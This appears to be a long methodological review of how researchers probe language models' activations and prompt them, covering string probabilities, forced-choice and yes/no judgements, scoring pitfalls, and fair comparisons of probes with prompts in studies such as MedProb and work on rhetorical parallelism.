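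A linear probe could decode the useful information in the middle layers, but only weakly. This information may have been simpler than the total, such as a sign that there was another object elsewhere. With three or four objects, copying activations usually moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it. The lack of effect in other layers has simple explanations. Near the end of the network, few or no layers remain to pass information from the patches to CLS. In the middle layers, later self-attention can add the original count to CLS again after the researcher replaces the activation there. The model may therefore use the information in an activation even if patching it has no effect, because the model may have another copy.

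## Studying the model's behaviour with prompts

Probes and interventions need a model's activations, which the companies behind most commercial models don't release, while prompts work with any model that returns text. Prompts are also better for some questions even when the activations are available. A model's output is direct evidence of what it will write in a given situation, whereas a probe's result is only indirect evidence. If researchers want to know which features of a text change the output, the simplest test is to change those features.

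### Changing the input to find causes

A probe's success shows a correlation between activations and labels, but a prompt experiment can test causes because the researcher controls the entire input. A model with fixed parameters computes the same probabilities whenever it gets the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. If replacing one word changes the probabilities by more than this, the replacement caused the change.

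In the agreement example, a researcher can vary the number of both nouns and record how strongly the model favours "are" over "is". An invented model might give these values:

| Beginning | log [P(are) / P(is)] |
|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | 3.0 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1.0 |
| The key to the cabinets | −0.5 |
| The key to the cabinet | −2.5 |

Changing "key" to "keys" adds 3.5, and changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" adds 2.0. The model gives the correct verb the higher probability in all four cases, so accuracy alone would not show the second noun's influence. Changing "key" to "keys" also changes how common the word is and perhaps how the tokenizer splits it, so a real experiment needs many different nouns.

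Behaviour alone can't identify the process inside the model, because different processes can produce the same answers. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, therefore put the most weight on test items for which competing hypotheses predict different results. For instance, a model that makes the verb agree with the first noun of the sentence, whatever its role, would also produce the correct verbs above. "Behind the door, the keys to the cabinet" separates the two hypotheses, because the first and last nouns are singular and only the subject, "keys", requires "are". Such tests can eliminate hypotheses about what the model responds to, but they don't locate the layer or activation that encodes the subject's number.

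### From string probabilities to written answers

A next-token model assigns a probability to a whole string of tokens w₁ … wₙ by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = Πᵢ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The model passes a minimal pair if it assigns a higher log probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so the effects of length and word frequency mostly cancel out. If the right choice depends on a context C, the researcher compares log P(sentence | C) for the two sentences, as Pasternak (2026) does in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*.

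Longer strings usually have lower probabilities simply because the product has more factors. The length-normalised form divides by the number of tokens:

(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Four tokens with a probability of 0.2 each have a total log probability of −6.4, and six tokens with 0.25 each have −8.3. The averages per token are −1.6 and −1.4, so normalising by length reverses the ranking. But normalising also favours words that the tokenizer splits into predictable fragments. After "ling" and "u", the fragment "istics" is almost certain, which raises the average. When strings have the same number of tokens, the total and the average give the same ranking.

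Cloze completion uses next-token prediction to test a model's factual knowledge. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues built a benchmark called LAMA from incomplete sentences. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The capital of France is __" and lists later studies that found the results of such tests inconsistent, inaccurate or unreliable. One difficulty is that a model can correctly continue this sentence with "a" (as in "a large city") instead of naming Paris.

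Researchers can't answer some questions with string probabilities. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) examines whether a model takes "he" to refer to John or to Bill. The next word is "he" under both readings, so its probability can't distinguish them, and the researcher has to ask the model which man "he" refers to.

A metalinguistic prompt can ask a yes/no question about one sentence or offer a forced choice. In a forced choice, the model gets both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the two numbers. Models may favour one number whatever the content, so the researcher presents each pair in both orders. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, average the two preferences:

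Δ = ½ (log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))

Here the grammatical sentence comes first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂. A positive Δ means the model prefers the grammatical sentence.

The following invented values show how "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and its counterpart with "is" might fare under three measurements:

| Measurement | With "are" | With "is" |
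|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of choosing the sentence when it comes first | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked whether it is grammatical | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In the first measurement, the model favours "are" by log(0.30/0.10) = 1.1. In the forced choice, it picks whichever sentence comes first, so it is right in only one of the two orders. But its preference for the first option is stronger when that option is correct, so Δ = ½ (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.5. In the yes/no test, the model accepts both sentences, so its accuracy is again 50%. But the log odds of "Yes" are higher for the grammatical sentence (2.2) than for the other (0.85), so comparing the two gives the right result.

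P(True) extends the yes/no form from sentences to answers. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, often the model's own, and asks whether the answer is true:

P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer, request for a verdict)

A general bias towards "True" need not lower the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

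All these measurements except cloze completion usually require token probabilities, which providers may withhold. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Without these probabilities, a researcher can sample the model's answers repeatedly and count them. If the model answers "Yes" with probability p, the standard error of the share estimated from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8, this is 0.13 with 10 samples and 0.04 with 100.

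Finally, the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of an answer a to a prompt x is then an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(a | x, r)

In practice, the researcher samples several of these texts. Each token the model writes requires another pass through the network, so this method measures what the model can work out over many steps, not just what is available at the end of the prompt. The written reasoning is weak evidence of how the model found the answer. Shah and colleagues cite studies in which the reasoning misrepresented the factors behind the answer, or in which the activations already contained information about the answer before the reasoning began.

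### Hu and Levy's comparison

Hu and Levy compared direct measurements with metalinguistic prompts on four tasks, ordered here by their distance from ordinary word prediction:

| Task | Material | Question to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | What word is most likely to come next? |
| Choose the more plausible word | 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which of these two words is more likely? |
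| Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs testing English syntax | Is this a good sentence of English? |
| Choose the better sentence | the same 735 pairs | Which is a better English sentence? |

The researchers wrote three prompts for each task. The first was a simple question that kept the sentence as close as possible to the point where the model answers. The second was an instruction that began with "You are a helpful writing assistant". The third was more complex and put the sentence before the question. They tested three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series and three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. Flan-T5 is trained to follow instructions. It fills gaps in a text, so to score a whole sentence they hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

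The direct measurement nearly always did best. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best with the instruction prompt, and two OpenAI models, which did relatively well with the complex question when choosing the more plausible word. The match mentioned earlier was weaker both for tasks and for prompts that were further from word prediction.

Every model that performed above chance did better when it saw both sentences than when it judged one at a time. The scoring probably accounts for part of this difference. In the single-sentence task, Hu and Levy scored the direct measurement by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences. They counted a prompted answer as correct only if "Yes" was more probable than "No" for the grammatical sentence, or "No" more probable than "Yes" for the ungrammatical one. The invented model above would score 100% on the direct test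 and 50% on the prompted one, although it ranks the sentences correctly both times. The last task compares the methods more fairly because both only have to rank the pair, and the direct measurement usually scored higher there too.

In a small test in Mandarin Chinese, by contrast, prompts did better than direct measurement when GPT-3.5 had to choose the better sentence, with 80% of cases right against 60%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may need some Chinese text before it can score a Chinese sentence well.

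### Results for newer and larger models

Hu and Levy left out chat models because OpenAI didn't provide their token probabilities. Song and colleagues later tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 minimal pairs and eight metalinguistic prompts. All the models scored above chance with both string probabilities and prompts. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored higher with string probabilities, while the larger ones scored higher with prompts.

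The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured a Cohen's κ of about 0.25 between them, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both methods are right on 85% of the pairs, they would agree on 74.5% by chance, and a κ of 0.25 means that they agree on about 81%. Both methods were usually right, but they mostly made errors on different pairs.

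Pasternak looked at how stress affects meaning. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a fine answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. String probabilities scored above chance for every model and higher than the prompts on the smaller ones. But forced choice produced the three highest scores, including the top score of 95.3% for the largest Gemma model, and scored much higher than string probabilities on several Gemma models.

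Pasternak removed the context to check whether the models used it. The larger models then scored only slightly above chance, so the context accounts for most of their success.

Pasternak's explanation for the strong forced-choice results is that models rarely emphasise a word without being asked, so the probabilities of sentences with emphasis are a noisy measure. In a forced choice, the sentences are part of the input and the model doesn't have to produce them. Pasternak tested this explanation by marking the stress with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday", which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but usually less for forced choice, which significantly beat string probabilities in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5.

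This supports the explanation, but forced choice also lets the model compare the two sentences side by side. That comparison may matter more, because yes/no questions did poorly even though they too present the sentence as input.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Cho applied Hu and Levy's design to implicatures, such as the inference from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". For six Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models, prompts nearly always led to the implicature more often than string probabilities did. However, the string-probability test compares "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent", and the extra word lowers the probability of the first sentence whatever the model infers. The prompted comparison always lists the implicature as option 1, so a model biased towards answering "1" would get a nearly perfect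 score. Both problems favour the prompts and could explain much of the difference.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

A dispute about whether language models know grammar also centred on the choice between measuring probabilities and asking questions. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence.

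Only 57.2% of the answers were correct. The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Counting only each model's most frequent answer to a sentence gave similar results, so the errors weren't just random variation. Dentella and her co-authors concluded that the belief that such models have human-like language competence should be reconsidered.

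They also objected that about 22% of the answers differed from the previous answer to the same sentence. They expected models to be at least as stable as people, since models don't get tired or distracted. But they ran the models with default settings, under which a model chooses its words partly at random. If "yes" has probability p each time, two consecutive answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.22 for p = 0.875. A model can therefore change its answer this often even if its probabilities never change.

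*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to whole sentences in pairs differing only in the grammatical feature under test. The models scored at or near 100% on seven of the eight types of construction. The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside each other, on which people were right only 47.1% of the time. The differences in probability also predicted which sentences people accepted, with absolute correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for the two davinci models.

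Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. Dentella and her co-authors had classified "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted sentences of this kind.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that applying different standards to people and models leads researchers to overestimate the models. This objection is fair for the minimal pairs, because people had to judge each sentence alone, whereas a probability comparison only tests whether the model correctly ranks two sentences, one of which is known to be wrong.

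In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, the models got the same instructions as the human participants, to respond with "C" for correct or "N" for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the original labels more often than people did.

For the davinci models, both sides' main results can be true, since the string probabilities distinguished the sentences and the answers did not. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against applying human standards to language models without justifying them. Dentella and her co-authors justify theirs by arguing that people who have learned a rule can reliably recognise violations of it. Hu and colleagues reply that producing well-formed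 sentences doesn't require being able to state the rules. GPT-4's results show that the older models' failure was not a general limit of language models.

### Sensitivity to wording and scoring

A conclusion based on one prompt may not hold if the prompt is reworded. Pasternak used two versions of the forced-choice prompt, which differed slightly in the instructions and in how the answer began. With the ordinary stress markers, forced choice significantly outperformed string probabilities on four models, but on three of them with only one version of the prompt. Cho found no consistent ranking of the three types of wording. According to Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu, GPT-4o's grammaticality judgements can match those of either experts or ordinary speakers, depending on how the prompt frames the task.

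The language of the prompt can have an even larger effect. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT got 94.3% right on a word-frequency task in Russian, 70.6% in Hebrew and 58.6% in English. Claude did worst in Russian, with 43.4%. Translating a task about words changes the task as well as the prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain these differences.

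Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. In the invented yes/no example, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for the grammatical sentence and 0.70 for the ungrammatical one. Suppose a new wording lowers the log odds of "Yes" by 1.5 for both. The probabilities become 0.67 and 0.34, and accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The difference in log odds between the two sentences stays the same, so a score that compares them wouldn't change.

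An unbalanced test can give higher scores to models that are biased towards one answer. In one part of the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, the correct answer is disproportionately often "yes". Newer models tended to have a weaker bias towards "yes" and therefore got lower scores. Balanced accuracy avoids this by calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer and averaging the results. A model that always answers "yes" then scores 50% on a yes/no test, whatever the mix of questions.

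Letting a model say that it doesn't know also changes its measured accuracy. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, first let models answer factual questions with "unsure" and then blocked the tokens for that answer. On questions about the most frequently mentioned entities in DBpedia, a database of facts, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. The lower score therefore reflected the model's caution as well as its knowledge. The higher score isn't a pure measure of knowledge either, because forcing an answer produces some lucky guesses.

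Errors can also arise when a program converts answers into scores. A model may output an explanation instead of one of the options, or start with a word other than "1" or "2". Song and colleagues therefore added "My answer is" to the end of the prompt before reading the probabilities. In the retest by Hu and colleagues, 4% of the davinci models' responses matched neither "C" nor "N".

A rule for matching answers can also be too lenient. Tao and colleagues counted a fact as known if any of the model's k most probable tokens shared three consecutive characters with the answer. With this rule, Llama 3 8B's score on DBpedia rose from 17.2% for the top token to 57.9% for the top five. But the rule also accepts Columbus, the capital of Ohio, when the correct answer is Columbia, the capital of South Carolina. Checking a sample of the scored answers by hand would show how often this happens.

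### Task demands

A prompt can fail because the model can't handle the task around the question. In a forced choice between two sentences, a model has to process the instructions, keep the sentences apart and match its preference to a number. Pasternak draws on a 2024 paper by Hu and Frank, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, as do Song and colleagues. Hu and Frank found that the gap between prompts and string probabilities shrinks as models get larger, which they attributed to larger models coping better with such demands.

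Prompting makes trends across model sizes hard to interpret. If a small model scores 55% on a prompted grammar test and a large one scores 90%, the large one may know more grammar or may only be better at answering questions. If the same models score 88% and 91% when measured by string probabilities, the second explanation becomes much more likely. When no direct measurement is possible, the researcher can add a control question with the same format but trivial content, such as which of two numbered sentences contains the word "cabinet". If a model fails this control, its failure on the real question is not evidence about its knowledge of grammar.

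Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with young children, who may know something but fail a test of it. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends borrowing their experimental methods. But a test with fewer demands isn't always better. If the claim is that a chatbot will give users correct grammar advice, the ability being tested includes following instructions, and string probabilities would overestimate it.

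### Contamination and sample size

A model may recognise test sentences that were in its training data. This contamination usually favours the correct answer, because a grammatical sentence is more likely to have appeared in print than the faulty version a researcher made from it. For their word-prediction task, Hu and Levy used 384 factual sentences that had been public since 2018, so they added news items from March 2023, after the models' training data ended. Pasternak's random symbols serve a similar purpose, since a model is unlikely to have encountered stress marked with "$:#" during training. String probabilities still beat chance on all 17 models, which suggests the models had learned something more general than particular marked phrases.

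Small tests produce unstable scores. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, DeepSeek scored 71.4%, 85.7% and 76.2% in three runs of the same quiz. Averaging over runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't make up for a small number of questions. If the questions are independent and accuracy is 80%, the standard error from the choice of questions is 9 percentage points for 20 questions and 1.3 for 1,000.

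Dentella and colleagues collected 2,400 answers, but they had only five ungrammatical sentences for each type of construction. Asking about each sentence ten times gives a good estimate of how a model answers those five. The researchers would have needed more sentences to estimate how the model handles the construction in general.

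## Comparing a classifier and a prompt on equal terms

Suppose a probe gets 90% of a set of questions right, while the model answers only 65% correctly when a researcher prompts it. The tempting conclusion is that the model has information it doesn't express. But the two methods usually differ in other ways as well:

| What differs | How it affects the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | The probe learns from hundreds or thousands, while the prompt often contains none | Use the same labels as examples in the prompt, or to train a prompt or the model |
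| Input | The activations may come from a longer text or an easier set of candidates | Record the activations while the model processes the prompt itself |
| Form of the answer | The probe picks a label, while the model may write something a program misreads | Compare the probabilities of the options |
| Tuning | The researcher picks the best of many layers and settings but tries one prompt | Try a similar number of prompts and choose on the same validation data |
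| Chance | A small set of questions may happen to favour one method | Test both on the same questions with a paired significance test |

### Free text, option likelihood and a probe

Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, measured how much the form of the answer matters. They studied vision-language models, which process an image together with text, on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Most questions had only the options "yes" and "no". The probe was a logistic regression that predicted the correct option from the activation at the last token of the prompt, so both methods had the same image, question and options. For the prompted score, the researchers either let the model write its answer (free text) or took the option with the highest log probability (option likelihood). Averaged over three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, the accuracies in per cent were:

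| Dataset | Free text | Option likelihood | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 56.1 | 58.4 | 85.7 |
| SLAKE (mainly radiology) | 64.0 | 67.9 | 78.2 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 59.3 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Average | 59.8 | 64.4 | 78.6 |

Option likelihood closed about a quarter of the average gap between free text and the probe, and more than half of the gap on VQA-RAD. Some of the improvement may come from removing randomness, since one of the three models, Qwen3-VL-8B, generated its written answers with random sampling.

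Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the remaining 14.2 points to richer access to the models' internal representations. But the probe was trained on between 820 and 1,000 labelled examples from the same dataset, while the prompts contained none. Several other results in the study suggest that these labels explain much of the gap.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on each dataset, training the models' own parameters further on its labelled examples. Prompting then did as well as probing on PATH-VQA, where the gap had been largest, but the probe stayed ahead on SLAKE (84.7% against 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% against 59.5%). Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so these figures don't describe the original models. Still, if training on labels is enough to close the gap on PATH-VQA, that gap is weak evidence that generating text suppresses information the model represents.

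Probes also lost most of their advantage when they were trained on a different dataset. For InternVL3-1B, a probe trained on PATH-VQA got 82.2% of that dataset's test questions right, compared with 62.8% for prompting. Probes trained on other medical datasets got between 55.4% and 63.0%.

In another test, the researchers replaced every image with a blank one and retrained the probes. On VQA-RAD, the new probes got 68.4% right for both Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen3-VL-8B, about the same as these models' written answers with the real images. The probes therefore needed only the labels and the wording of the questions to match a prompted model that had the picture. Probes trained with the real images scored about 7 points higher than the blank-image probes on VQA-RAD and about 16 points higher on SLAKE, so they also extract information from the images. The study didn't run this test on PATH-VQA.

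### Giving the prompt the same labels

The simplest remedy is to add labelled examples to the prompt, but this can make the answers worse. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues added three examples, average accuracy fell for six of nine models, although it rose from 72.4% to 78.3% for the largest, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. (The paper's appendix labels these as probing results, but the figures without examples exactly match the prompted accuracies in its main results.) Three examples are also far fewer than the probe's 1,000.

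A classifier trained only on the text shows how much accuracy is possible with labels but without the model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) classified user requests by the capabilities they require, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all three of the study's dimensions. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe scored 94.0% and a prompt with four examples scored 68.0%. A classifier trained on word counts scored 83.3%, and one trained on short sequences scored 86.0%. Training on labeled text without activations therefore closes 18 points of the 26-point gap between the prompt and the probe.

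The other 8 points are better evidence that the activations contain more than these surface features. The probe's lead over the text classifiers was larger on 220 requests with misleading wording, where it scored 60.5% and the best text classifier scored 38.6%.

Fine-tuning can use as many labels as the probe, but it may need more of them to work well. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compared probes with fine-tuning on tasks in which a model judges texts. With the same 5,000 examples, the probes did better at every model size on text quality and common-sense reasoning. According to the paper, fine-tuning should overtake them with enough labels, because it adjusts far more parameters. Using equal numbers of examples can therefore favour the probe. Plotting both accuracies against the number of labels shows whether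 the gap is closing.

### A trained prompt as a probe

Researchers can also train the prompt and leave the model's parameters fixed. *Probing via Prompting* did this in 2022 with GPT-2, a small model by current standards. (Toshniwal's method of the same name is different.) To classify the word "brand" in a sentence, the researchers gave GPT-2 the sentence, a separator, the word "brand" and an end marker. They also added a new token to the vocabulary for each possible label.

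In front of all this they placed a prefix of 200 virtual tokens. Virtual tokens work like words in the input, but training can give them any vectors, including ones that match no real word. Training adjusted only the prefix, to make the correct label token as probable as possible after the end marker. The prediction is the label y with the highest value of

P(label token y | prefix, sentence, word)

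Instructions in ordinary English had worked poorly on GPT-2 in preliminary tests. For parts of speech, the trained prefix and two kinds of probe got these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
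| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

With the same labels, the prompt did at least as well as the probes on the real tags. It outperformed logistic regression, but that comparison is uneven because the logistic regression probe used only the last layer, while the MLP used a weighted average of all layers and the prefix could influence the whole network.

The methods rank in different orders under the two standard controls. On the untrained network, the prefix learned almost nothing compared with always guessing the most common tag, which would score 12.6%. By this measure, it is the best of the three methods at not learning the task by itself. By selectivity, it is the worst and logistic regression is the best.

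The results on random tags help explain the contradiction. The prefix got 74.5% of them right on the trained network but only 7.7% on the untrained one, so it can evidently memorise words, but only on a trained network. A prefix acts through the model's own layers, and it can do little through random ones. A separate probe needs only activations that preserve some information about the word, which random layers also provide. The paper suggests a similar explanation. An untrained network is therefore a poor test of how much a trained prompt can learn by itself.

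The methods also gave different results for where GPT-2 encodes parts of speech. Of the five properties tested, the MLP probe located this one in the lowest layers on average. When the researchers trained the prefix while removing the attention heads it didn't need, the heads that remained for parts of speech were in the highest layers on average.

A trained prefix shows what the model can express after someone has optimised its input with thousands of labels, but a user might not be able to get the same answers by asking in ordinary words.

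### Equal tuning and paired tests

Probes usually get more tuning than prompts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose each probe's regularisation penalty by cross-validation and its layer on separate validation data, but used one prompt format per model. They cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which switching between equivalent prompt formats changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

Changing the prompt also changes the activations. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and varied how much reasoning the prompt asked for. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, asking for reasoning didn't make the answers less accurate, but it could greatly change how well the probe separated correct from incorrect ones. The probes generally did worst with prompts that asked for medium-length reasoning. A comparison should therefore include both methods' results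 for every prompt tried, because the prompt that gives the best answers may be a bad one for the probe.

Once both methods have answered the same questions, McNemar's test can show whether the difference might be luck. It considers only the questions that exactly one method got right. If the methods are equally good, each of these is as likely to favour the probe as the prompt, like a coin toss. Suppose that on 200 questions the probe scores 71% and the prompt 64%, a difference of 14 questions. The result depends on how often they disagree:

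| | Only the probe is right | Only the prompt is right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent disagreement | 32 | 18 | 0.065 |
| Rare disagreement | 20 | 6 | 0.009 |

The two accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. *MedProb* found that the probe was significantly better than free text in eight of nine comparisons, but didn't report the test for option likelihood, the stronger prompted method. Even a tiny p-value can't show that the gap comes from the model's activations rather than the labels used to train the probe.

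### When position solves the task

Giving a probe and a prompt unequal inputs can create a gap between their results that looks like hidden knowledge. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes and prompts on rhetorical parallelism. They used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine in which an expert had marked parallel passages, such as (in translation) "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened". Each method received one passage, the anchor, and had to rank other passages from the same sermon by how parallel they were to it.

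The main measure was mean average precision (MAP), which is the mean of the average precision over all anchors. An anchor's average precision is based on the share of parallel passages among the candidates ranked so far, calculated at the rank of each parallel passage and then averaged. If an anchor's two parallel passages rank first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

An MLP probe on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached a MAP of 0.93. When prompted, the model's instruction-tuned version scored 0.18 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.17. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the structure is "linearly decodable yet inaccessible" through instructions.

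Both prompted scores are about what guessing would give. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, warns that the expected score of a random ranking is not simply the share of relevant items, and that the difference is large for small sets. Suppose R of N candidates are relevant. In a random order, rank k has a relevant candidate with probability R/N. When it does, the expected share of relevant candidates up to that rank is [1 + (k − 1)(R − 1)/(N − 1)]/k. Adding these up over all ranks and dividing by R gives

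E(AP) = (1/N) Σₖ [1 + (k − 1)(R − 1)/(N − 1)] / k

The prompts listed 20 candidates. If one of them is parallel, the expected score for a random ranking is 0.18, although the share of relevant candidates is only 0.05. With two parallel passages, the expected score is 0.22. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, also derive the variance, which shows how far a random score is likely to differ from this average. A second measure supports the same reading, since the prompted Llama models ranked a parallel passage above a non-parallel one in only 47% to 48% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

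The answer format may have been too demanding for them, since they had to score each of the 20 candidates from 0 to 10, give reasons for the top three and put everything into a prescribed data structure. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 with such prompts, which shows that the task can be solved from the text provided but is not evidence of what Llama's activations encode.

The distance between passages is a simpler explanation for the probe's score than knowledge of rhetoric. Parallel passages are usually close together, while the non-parallel candidates came from elsewhere in the sermon. A ranker that received only the distance between two passages, in tokens, had a MAP of 0.984, higher than any ranker that used only activations. Even ranking by the cosine similarity between the passages' activations, which requires no training, scored 0.89.

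The activations came from a single pass over the whole sermon, so nearby passages shared most of their context and could have similar activations for that reason alone. The prompts contained only 50 tokens of context and listed the candidates in random order to remove clues from position, so only the probe had access to the most useful clue.

McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that distance dominates the results, but still interpret the gap as encoded knowledge that Llama can't access. The experiment shows that a probe can separate the parallel passages from the sampled alternatives and that these Llama models can't rank the candidates when prompted this way, but it doesn't show that the activations encode parallelism.

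It doesn't rule this out either. Adding the activations to the distance raised MAP only from 0.9843 to 0.9845, but distance alone left almost no room for improvement. The word "linearly" also needs a caveat, because the best score came from an MLP. Even the linear ranker received products and absolute differences of the two passages' coordinates, so it was not a linear probe on the activations themselves.

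### The missing control

A fair test would take the activations from the prompt itself:

1. Put the anchor first, followed by 20 candidates in random order, so that the activations at each candidate can depend on the anchor. Choose the non-parallel candidates from the sentences directly before and after the parallel passages, so that a shared topic doesn't identify the right ones.
2. Record the activation at the end of each candidate in this prompt, and train the probe on sermons that don't appear in the test.
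3. Label the candidates with letters and rank them by the probability that the model assigns to each letter, averaged over several random orders.
4. Train a prefix on the same labelled sermons as the probe.
5. As a control question in the same format, add an exact copy of the anchor to the list and ask the model to find it.

If the probe's score now fell to chance, position would probably explain the original 0.93. If the probe and the trained prefix both did well, the information would be present and the original prompt would have failed to bring it out. The claim that Llama encodes parallelism but can't express it would be much more convincing if the probe did well and the model passed the copy test, but the prefix and the ordinary prompt still failed.

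The researcher could also run the reverse experiment, giving the model the whole sermon with the candidates marked in their original places. If the prompted score rose sharply, this would suggest that the missing context had caused part of the gap.

### When the two scores agree

McGovern and colleagues also tested narrative parallelism, using short stories that crowdworkers wrote to illustrate proverbs. Two stories count as parallel if they illustrate the same proverb. For instance, a business founder's memories of hard times match a story about a presenter who learns from rejection, because both illustrate "That which does not kill us makes us stronger". On this task, the best probe on the 1-billion-parameter Llama and the prompted Llama models all had a MAP of about 0.35. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the information is weakly encoded and weakly accessible, and they treat the agreement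 between the two methods as support for probing.

But the prompted models were probably guessing here too, since they ranked only 45% to 49% of pairs correctly. By the formula above, a random ranking of 20 stories would score 0.35 on average if five of them shared the anchor's proverb. The paper gives the numbers of parallel and non-parallel stories only as "X" and "Y", so it's unclear whether the probe beat chance. Its score hardly varied between layers, from 0.33 to 0.35, as it would if it found nothing at any of them. If so, the agreement would only mean that both methods had failed. The stories do contain enough information for the task, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82.

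A probe and a prompt can also have equal scores well above chance but get different questions right. If each gets 70% of the questions right, there may be as many as 60% that only one of them gets right.

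## When the classifier and the answers disagree

Some researchers claim that language models contain factual knowledge they don't express. Their main evidence is that a probe sometimes identifies the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues observed in 2023 that probes and a model's answers sometimes disagree about what is true. Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that a model can encode a correct answer while writing a wrong one. They found that information about correctness is concentrated in particular tokens of the answer, so whether the two methods agree can depend on which token the probe reads.

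In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe may correctly classify single answers as right or wrong by detecting only the model's uncertainty. For example, a model can represent "BMW" as a doubtful answer to a question without representing the right answer. They therefore tested whether the correct answers to a question score higher than the incorrect ones.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

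A scoring method S uses the model to give each possible answer to a question q a number. Gekhman and colleagues define the model's knowledge of the fact, as measured by S, as the share of correct–incorrect pairs that S ranks correctly:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (number of all pairs)

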